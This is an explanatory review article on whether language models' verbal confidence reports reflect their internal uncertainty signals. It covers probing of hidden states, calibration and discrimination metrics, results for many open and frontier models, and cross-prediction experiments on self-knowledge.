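# Whether Language Models' Self-Reports Draw on Their Internal Uncertainty

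## What it would mean for a self-report to reflect internal uncertainty

A large language model can be asked how confident it is in an answer, and it can reply with a percentage or choose from a list of phrases running from "no chance" to "almost certain". Researchers call this stated, verbal or verbalized confidence. It is one kind of self-report, which is anything a model says about itself. A model's internal activity also carries signals that vary with how likely its answer is to be right, and researchers can measure those signals directly. Whether stated confidence draws on these signals matters to anyone who uses it to decide which answers to check.

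Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney, 90% sure". The capital is Canberra, but one miss proves little, since even perfectly judged 90% answers are wrong one time in ten. The harder question is where the 90 came from. The model's internal activity may have favoured Sydney just as strongly, in which case the number accurately reported a mistaken state. Or the internal activity may have been split between Sydney and Canberra, and the model wrote 90 because it nearly always writes something close to 90. This second explanation is a real possibility, at least for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, right or wrong, even though their internal signals are informative.

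### What a model has inside it to report

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write an answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. In the Australian case, the model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.40, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. These output probabilities are the easiest internal uncertainty signal to obtain.

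The model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates its answer. After writing "Sydney", it computes probabilities for what comes next and selects "90". Nothing in this procedure forces the 90 to agree with the earlier 0.55. The two could be linked, because the model can use what it computed at earlier tokens when it writes later ones, but training would have had to create that link.

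A language model has a series of layers, often several dozen, between its input and its output probabilities. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for each token, and the list at one layer for one token is a hidden state. These numbers have no labels, so to find out whether they carry information about correctness, researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as its input. They run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at a chosen point, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict those marks. They then score the probe on questions not used for fitting. The usual probe is a weighted sum turned into a probability: p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, the weights w and the constant b are set during fitting, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers keep probes this simple on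 purpose because a linear probe, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, can extract what a state encodes but is too weak to learn the task by itself.

Programming tasks give a clean example, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's code would pass, based on the hidden state at the last token of the task description, before the model had written any code. The probe scored 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The length of the task description alone scored 0.657, which is well below the probe but better than chance. A probe also may not carry over to new material. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the hidden state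 after a model had read a question, and found that they faltered on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

A successful probe supports the claim that an internal signal exists. It is a separate claim that the model's report draws on the signal, and a third that the model's decision to answer, abstain (decline to answer) or ask for clarification depends on the signal or the report. Discussions often conflate these claims, but a model could have a signal that its report doesn't draw on, and its decision could depend on neither.

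Information inside a model can affect its choices without affecting its reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had numerical weights for product features, so one might care a lot about noise and little about price when choosing a washing machine. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers inferred the weights the model was using from its choices, then asked it to report them in a separate conversation. Early in training, the model's choices followed the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. Later in the same run, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had not trained the model to report anything.

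Evidence links a model's stated confidence to its internal states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that a model stores a representation of confidence just after its answer and retrieves it when it writes the confidence number. This representation accounts for variation in the number beyond what token probabilities explain. However, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. A self-report can apparently draw on something internal that is not quite the chance of being correct.

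A model's decisions may also follow an internal signal without the model first reporting it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that, among models that sometimes answered "I don't know", those replies correlated strongly with the probe's score. This correlation does not show whether the signal caused the models to abstain.

### Four ways an accurate report can arise

Suppose a model's stated confidence does turn out higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. At least four explanations would fit.

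1. **Input cues.** The question is long, or concerns an obscure village, or asks for the product of two nine-digit numbers. Anyone who read it would expect a worse answer, and the model lowers its number for the same reason.
2. **Knowledge of how models like it usually do.** Training text contains a great deal about what chatbots get wrong. A model can repeat this about itself without consulting anything inside itself, much as a new driver can quote the accident rate for new drivers.
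3. **The same computation that produces the answer.** The model works out an answer, or begins to, and the closeness of the race between "Sydney" and "Canberra" feeds straight into the number.
4. **A separate computation about that computation.** Some state in the model stands for a fact about its own processing, such as that the answer was a guess, and the report comes from that state.

A model can produce fairly good confidence scores from input cues or general knowledge, without drawing on its uncertainty about the particular answer. Probes have a similar problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe that ranks answers to many different questions can succeed by recognizing hard questions. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules this out. In that paper, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little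 across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still distinguished between two answers to the same question.

### Strong and weak notions of introspection

Introspection, in ordinary use, is finding out about one's own mind in a way that nobody else can. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a strong version of it in language models. The first is privileged access: the report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. In practice this means that the model can use information about itself that an equally informed outside predictor, such as another model shown the same question, cannot. (Philosophers draw a finer line. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) reserves "privileged" for self-knowledge that is more secure than other knowledge, and calls access "peculiar" when the method is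 unavailable to others. The tests on language models mix the two.)

Their other condition is second-order computation. The report must come from a state that represents something about the model's own processing, whereas first-order states represent only the question and its answer. Privileged access does not guarantee this. Everything a model does depends on hidden states, but nobody thinks it introspects when it labels a film review as positive. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state grows too large. Its output might be reliable and would depend on an internal state, but the rule does not represent anything about the model's processing. They make the same point about a model that silently generates its answer and reports a property of it. This self-simulation, the "same computation" explanation above, gives privileged access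 without second-order computation.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a similar standard with four criteria. A report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. The influence must run inside the model, not through text that the model has already written and can reread. Finally, the model must have represented the fact about itself internally before putting it into words. Accurate but ungrounded reports are easy to find. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because training taught it the phrase. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence on the last criterion, which is usually the difficult one.

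Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding definition. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Google's Gemini failed to meet even this definition when it wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. In their view, it met the definition when it inferred from the sober style of its own text that its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, was low.

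In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that somebody who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever has not introspected. They argue that introspection requires a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same compute or less. They also reran the sampling temperature test on four models from mid-2025. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were. These results are fairly strong evidence against the temperature example, but they don't refute the weaker definition.

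The weaker definition has a precedent in the view, held by some philosophers and psychologists, that human self-knowledge is also largely inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes how Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that shoppers did not realize that the position of a pair of stockings had influenced their choice, and that people's explanations of their own behavior closely matched the guesses of outside observers. If people learn about themselves with the same tools they use on others, it seems odd to demand more of a machine. Few people think that all self-knowledge works this way, however, and even Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know their current sensations more directly. A different tradition, following Gareth Evans, holds that a person asked "do you think there will be a third world war?" answers by thinking about the world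 rather than by looking inward. A model whose confidence comes from its attempt to answer a question would be doing something similar.

Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the 90 does not need it to come from second-order computation. If the number comes from self-simulation, it still changes when the model's uncertainty changes, which is what the user needs. Privileged access matters more, because without it an outside predictor that uses less compute could supply the same number.

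### Calibration and discrimination

We need to be able to assess how good a confidence number is before asking where it comes from, and there are two separate measures. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

If a model answers seven of ten questions correctly and reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for distinguishing the correct answers from the wrong ones.

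The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds. A perfect score is zero. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half a win. Here are three imaginary models that each get the same seven out of ten answers right.

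| Model | Confidence on the seven right answers | Confidence on the three wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all | 70% on all | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% on all | 85% on all | 0.29 | 1 |
| C | 90% on five, 50% on two | 90% on one, 50% on two | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Model B is badly overconfident on its wrong answers, with an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. Yet a user who threw out every answer below 90% confidence would keep all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Model C has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer's confidence is higher in 10 pairs, equal in 9 and lower in 2. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 14.5 / 21, or 0.69. Real systems are more like C than B. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds AUROC mostly between 0.70 and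 0.85.

Calibration also depends on both the model and the set of questions. Model A looks perfectly calibrated across all ten questions, but on the three it missed, it said 70% and was right 0% of the time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes calibration both for rewarding constant confidence and for depending on the choice of questions, and notes that it is still the main criterion in the field. Discrimination is usually better evidence of whether a report draws on an internal signal, because a model that knows only its average accuracy can match it by reporting that number for every question.

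Both measures compare confidence with correctness, not with the model's internal uncertainty. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that these two comparisons can give different results. If the model in the opening case had internally assigned "Sydney" a probability of 0.9, then "90% sure" was faithful to its internal state even though the answer was wrong.

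### The order of the tests

The natural first step is to measure an internal signal and the model's stated confidence on the same questions, because if the two do not move together, there is little left to explain. If they do, the next step is to test whether the model predicts its own behavior, and then its own correctness, better than an outside predictor does. The model's advantage could still come from cues in the input that the outside predictor failed to use, so the next step is to control for those. Tracing the computation inside the model takes more work, so it comes after these checks. This involves changing hidden states and observing whether the stated confidence changes with them. A model trained to give better confidence estimates may have learned to read its own state or only to recognize hard questions, so the earlier checks have to be repeated on the trained model. The last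 test is whether changing the report, or the signal behind it, changes what the model does when it can answer, abstain or ask.

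## Measuring internal uncertainty and stated confidence on the same questions

The first test uses questions with known answers. The model answers each one, and the researchers keep those answers fixed. For each answer, they record whether it was right, an internal uncertainty signal, and the model's stated confidence. They can then compute ECE and AUROC for both the signal and the stated confidence, and measure how strongly the two correlate. The correlation matters because both can have an AUROC of 0.75 while giving low scores to different answers, in which case the stated confidence can hardly be drawing on that signal.

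All measurements for a question must concern the same answer. If a model answers "Sydney", its stated confidence should be compared with the probability of "Sydney", even if the dataset's official answer is "Canberra". Kim and Kang (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that scoring the official answer instead of the model's own lowered the probability by 0.46 on average.

### Choosing the internal signal

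One way to measure internal uncertainty is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. Most answers have several tokens, so Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The text that comes before the answer greatly affects this score. Kim and Kang computed the probability of the same answers after different prompts, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions from four datasets. The average AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. The models' stated confidence, which stayed the same throughout, scored 0.70. The choice of prompt therefore determines whether the models appear to know more or less than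 they report. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. A model given a bare question would often begin with a full sentence, which probably explains why a one-word answer gets a low probability there. The prompt that produced the answer is the natural choice for measuring a model's internal uncertainty about that answer.

Researchers can measure agreement across samples even when a company does not reveal token probabilities. They ask the same question, for example, ten times with random token selection switched on, then take the share of replies that match the answer being tested. If six of the ten replies are "Sydney", that answer scores 0.6. This measures output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's replies are on a single answer, right or wrong, so a model that always makes the same mistake gets a high score. Asking ten times also costs ten times as much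 as asking once. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this method on gpt-4.1-mini with 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for stated confidence, but 50 questions are too few to show which is better.

The third option is a probe, and the main danger is training it for too long. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, trained a full copy of a language model to predict whether answers were right. They tracked its Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. On unfamiliar datasets, the score rose from 0.184 early in training to 0.258 after extended training. They suspect that earlier papers found stated confidence superior partly because those papers compared it with overtrained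 predictors.

### Asking for the stated confidence

Researchers usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten phrases, each covering a tenth of the probability scale, so that "Likely" meant 0.6 to 0.7.

Models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the 0–100 scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini reported a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

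When a model reports only a few confidence values, they separate right answers from wrong ones less well, even if they reflect an internal signal. Suppose a model reports 95 for 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and 80 for the rest. A right answer then gets a higher value than a wrong one in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of pairs and ties with it in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. With ties counting half, the AUROC is 0.60. The internal signal might rank the answers much better, but rounding to two values would hide this.

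Dai and Wang found that every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat more efficiently on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. But in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), a scale of 0 to 9 made the bunching worse and left the ranking about as useful as before. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the reports still clustered near the top. If the models had been translating an inner estimate onto the scale they were given, the reports should have spread out.

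A model's stated confidence estimates different quantities before and after it answers. *CALIBER* (2026) defines the first as the probability of success given only the question, and the second as the probability given the question, the reasoning and the answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) collected both from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On mathematics, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 afterwards, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 0.72 to 0.75. On logic questions, Sonnet's fell from 0.77 to 0.70, a drop not much bigger than the variation between runs. Confidence stated after answering suits this test better, because an estimate based only on the question is more likely to rest on input cues.

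A model can give its confidence in the same reply as its answer or in a separate call. In a separate call, it reads its answer as text and may judge it as it would anyone else's. In one version, called P(True), researchers ask the model whether its answer is true and take the probability it assigns to the token "True" as its confidence. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence had an AUROC of 0.81 when the model stated it as a number in its first reply and 0.51 with P(True). The two methods also differ in format, so the separate call may not explain the whole gap.

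Researchers can also swap in an answer that the model did not give and see whether its stated confidence changes. Kim and Kang's models gave the official answer only 0.056 more confidence, on a scale of 0 to 1, than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question, and gave both the same number in 46% of pairs. Much of the stated confidence in these small models seems to depend on the question rather than the answer.

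Reasoning first changes a model's reported confidence less than one might expect. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model was made to answer immediately, and its confidence had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its confidence after reasoning. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high effort. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more questions right, so this isn't clear evidence that reasoning improves confidence reports.

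### Whether different formats measure the same thing

If stated confidence reflects an internal quantity, it should stay much the same when researchers make small changes to how they ask for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using factual and mathematical questions on five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They set their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. Each model gave its confidence as a number, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice to answer or pass.

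They had required rank correlations of at least 0.60 between formats, but the number and the label correlated at 0.13, the label and the choice at 0.25, and the number and the choice at −0.07.

The numerical confidence reports performed worst, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or higher. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that had just reported 90 should therefore never pass, but these models passed on 27% of such questions.

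Ghosh and colleagues also show that a poor signal can score well on calibration. On 842 questions where they had all three measures, the recalibrated labels of stated confidence had the best ECE, at 0.037, compared with 0.050 for a probe and 0.070 for agreement across samples. But the labels had the worst resolution, which is how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence levels. Their resolution was 0.032, compared with 0.052 for the probe and 0.064 for agreement. The labels had a low ECE because they stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%.

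All five models come from one family and are small by current standards. Larger models may be more consistent. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty" in the prompt, and found that larger models' reports varied less across prompts. Still, anyone running this test should use at least two formats before treating the result as a fact about the model.

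### What the comparisons have found

The forecasting study is the best example of stated confidence ranking answers as well as a probe does. Its main model has 8 billion parameters and predicts news events from articles in its prompt. On 3,020 forecasts, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.758, and a probe on the model's hidden states had 0.756. Stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093 compared with 0.044 for the probe. The model was overconfident in the upper half of the scale, where forecasts it put at 93% were right 70% of the time and those it put at 75% were right 44% of the time.

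The same paper has some evidence that the two signals agree about individual forecasts, which equal AUROCs alone do not show. In 1,792 cases, the researchers removed an article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, then recorded how far each signal moved. The probe and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and the sizes of their movements had a rank correlation of 0.57. These results are consistent with the report drawing on the state that the probe reads, although both could also be responding separately to the article.

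The result did not carry over to two general-purpose models in the same study. The probe's AUROC was 0.78 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.77 for GLM-4.7-Flash, compared with 0.69 and 0.67 for stated confidence. But the probe used hidden states from the reasoning, where the model had sometimes already written its answer or a probability. When the researchers excluded those cases, the probe's lead was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and an inconclusive 0.06 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

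Other comparisons mostly favor the internal signal. Kumaran tested four models, including GPT-4o and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, on multiple-choice questions. Answer-token probability had AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number and 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated as a phrase. In the five open models Kale tested, the best probes beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.15 after the model had answered. Xu and colleagues found a large gap even in a model trained to state its confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, the model's reports had an AUROC of 0.60, while the team's separate predictor scored 0.75 on the same answers.

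The most striking results are from *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), which tested two models of about 2 billion parameters on photographs of food, some of them blurred, dark or otherwise degraded. The models had to choose among four dishes. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. The AUROC was typically near 0.5 for its stated confidence and usually above 0.9 for its token probability.

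This evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. Each condition had about 100 photographs, and the model got only one of the clean ones wrong, so its AUROC of 0.92 there depends on how a single wrong answer ranked against 99 right ones. Heavy glare is more informative, with 13 errors and AUROCs of 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence. Severe darkness produced about 78 errors, far more than any other condition, and token probability no longer did better than stated confidence (0.62 against 0.68, with wide margins of error). Accuracy in severe darkness fell to 22%, but the model still reported 87% confidence. Ferdous also used only one prompt template per model, which may have encouraged the model to keep giving the same number. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a readable number in only one of five pilot attempts.

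### Figures for frontier models

Outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of closed models, so most of the comparisons above use open ones. For large commercial models, published work from 2026 mainly shows how good stated confidence is, without comparing it to an internal signal. The table gives results for confidence that these models stated with or after an answer.

| Model | Questions | AUROC | ECE | Source |
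|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Knowledge, arithmetic, misconceptions | 0.88 | 0.08 | Dai and Wang |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Knowledge, arithmetic, misconceptions | 0.79 | 0.15 | Dai and Wang |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual recall | 0.61 | 0.19 | Kale |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.32 | Kale |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual recall | 0.70 | 0.08 | Kale |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.11 | Kale |
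| GPT-5 mini | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.18 | Xu and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mathematics | 0.58 | 0.30 | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.15 | Xu and colleagues |

All of these are better than chance, some only barely. The ECE figures are hard to compare across papers. Kale chose questions so that no more than 65% of the answers were right, which makes a model that habitually reports a confidence of 95 look worse than it would in ordinary use.

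Newer models still report high confidence. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol reported a confidence of 90 or more on 123 answers. Its confidence on those answers averaged 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's reported confidence varied more.

ConfidenceBench reports more favorable results. On its 200 private multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random and reporting 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. However, a quarter of the questions are deliberately unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can correctly report 25% on those questions without access to its own uncertainty.

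Gemini 3.1 Pro performed quite differently when the format changed. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) asked 20 models to keep or withdraw each of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers, right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones, and GPT-5.4 did so 28 points more often. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. The questions differed from those in ConfidenceBench, so format is only part of the explanation, but a model that scores well when it states its confidence as a number can still be poor at judging which answers to keep.

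### Why a gap is not proof of unreported knowledge

When a probe predicts correctness better than a model's stated confidence does, that does not by itself show that the model has more information than it reports. The probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, usually from the same dataset as the test, while the model states its confidence without seeing any of those labels.

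Knowing which answers were correct can be enough to repair a model's calibration. In the forecasting study, replacing each stated 93% with 70% and each 75% with 44% would remove much of the gap in ECE without using the model's internal states. The researchers tried something similar on competition mathematics, with a model trained to state its confidence. After recalibration, its reports had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

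A gap in discrimination is harder to dismiss, because recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order doesn't change AUROC. But the probe may only be detecting which questions are hard. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 factual settings, at the layer where the probe first became informative, it did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. Xu and colleagues retrained an entire model as their predictor, so it could have learned to check answers in ways that the original model never did.

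Answer-token probability can be calculated without knowing which answers are correct, so a gap like the one Kumaran found is better evidence that the model's stated confidence leaves out information available inside the model. The choice of prompt and the clustering of stated confidence around a few values can still exaggerate the gap.

A fairer comparison would adjust stated confidence using the same graded answers that trained the probe, round the probe's scores to as few levels as the model uses, and include a classifier trained only on the question text. If the probe still performed best, the hidden states would contain information about correctness beyond what the stated confidence and the question's wording provide. The model might still be unable to use that information when it states its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar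 (2026) that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence are orthogonal in the hidden states.

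## Testing whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does

Researchers can also compare a model's self-reports with a second language model's predictions about it. A model with privileged access to itself should predict itself better than the second model does, provided both have had the same chance to learn about it. The comparison is easiest when the models are asked about behavior rather than confidence. Researchers can check a prediction such as "my answer would be an even number" by asking the model the question, whereas whether an answer is right also depends on facts about the world.

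*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) introduced this design, known as cross-prediction. The models it tested are now well out of date, but researchers still copy the design and argue about the result.

### The cross-prediction design

Suppose we want to test whether Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicts its own behavior better than OpenAI's GPT-4o predicts Llama's.

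1. The researchers give Llama many short prompts, such as a number sequence to continue or a business decision with two options, and record its answers with random token selection switched off.
2. They reduce each answer to a property, such as its second character, whether it is an even number, or whether it favors making money.
3. They fine-tune Llama, meaning they train it further, on 30,000 hypothetical questions. Each one begins "Suppose you were asked the following", gives a prompt, and asks for a property of the answer. The recorded property is the correct reply.
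4. They fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's answers.
5. They ask both models hypothetical questions from six datasets that neither saw in training, and compare the predictions with what Llama actually does.

The researchers asked for a property of the answer rather than the whole answer, because a model could give its whole answer by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked" and answering the question. They also had the models predict without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning shifted Llama's behavior slightly, so they trained GPT-4o on answers from the fine-tuned Llama, the model it would have to predict in the test. They then swapped the roles, because if Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, that might only mean that Llama is the better predictor.

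The baseline is the score from always guessing the most common answer. If Llama continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, a predictor that always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time without any self-knowledge.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as that baseline. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its own behavior rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Each model also predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, except on whether it would give in to pressure.

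| Behavior to predict | Target predicting itself | Other model predicting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B on unseen tasks | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o on unseen tasks | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B gives in to pressure | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4 showed a similar advantage on the unseen tasks, while GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

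One of the paper's smaller experiments comes closest to the subject of uncertainty. A model asked to name an animal might answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second letter of its answer, it should then answer "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The fine-tuning data contained only the single answer given with randomness switched off, so it contained no information about these proportions. On the animal task, the average error in Llama's predicted proportions fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behavior, but only to 21.3 after cross-prediction training. Llama's improvement was smaller for other properties. These predictions seem to reflect how consistent the model's answers are, not how likely they are to be right.

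Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behavior to test whether its predictions would change too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where this changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. Most of its predictions therefore did not match the new answers, but if it had relied on a memorized description of its earlier behavior, they would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

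The method failed on long responses. Models could not beat the baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. The training also did not carry over to most other tests of self-knowledge. On a benchmark of models' knowledge about themselves and their situation, the only clear gain was on a task about predicting tokens, which closely resembles the training.

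### A hypothetical question may only rerun the original one

One of the paper's examples asks a model for the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". The model might internally complete the phrase with "Fuji" and report the "u". A skeptic can say that fine-tuning merely taught the model to ignore the words "Suppose you were asked", which leaves an ordinary two-step question about mountains. On this view, the model predicts its own behavior better than another model does because it answers the same question the same way both times.

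Binder and colleagues themselves suggest much the same mechanism, self-simulation, which would explain the failures on long responses. A model can settle on "Fuji" before writing anything, but it can't compute a whole film review in advance. The untrained models did badly, which supports Binder and colleagues by showing that not every model recognizes the hypothetical question as a rephrasing of the original. But that doesn't answer the skeptic, who thinks the fine-tuning taught models to recognize it.

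An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes the skeptical reading more plausible. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use particular words, chosen at random from a list of 50, as the first or second word of its answers. The model then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in training. The fine-tuning had apparently linked each word to its question strongly enough that the model also produced the word when asked to predict its answer. The same could have happened when GPT-4o learned Claude's answers. The test was easy, however, because the researchers limited the model's output to the 50 words.

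A rerun, like any self-simulation, can still produce a useful confidence report, so the objection mainly affects the claim that the result is evidence of second-order computation. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than other models, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. He doesn't think these results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

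### A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other

A self-prediction advantage can also arise without any special access. Suppose two models give the same answer to 60% of prompts, and each predicts the target's answer by working out what it would say itself. The target is then right every time and the other model 60% of the time. This 40-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the two models' answers. A third model that agrees with the target on 98% of prompts would trail it by only two points.

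Training the other model on the target's behavior is supposed to correct for this, but GPT-4o's plateau at 35.2% suggests that the correction was far from complete. GPT-4o may have stopped there because it lacked access to Llama's internal states, or because training on 30,000 examples is a poor way to learn another model's habits. Binder and colleagues did not test a close relative of either model, which would have helped separate these explanations.

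In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared a model with both related and unrelated models on a task that directly concerns its internals. They fine-tuned several models to describe which kinds of text activate particular features in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. A language model then graded the descriptions against reference ones on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features. Its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and its chat version 77.1, while the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

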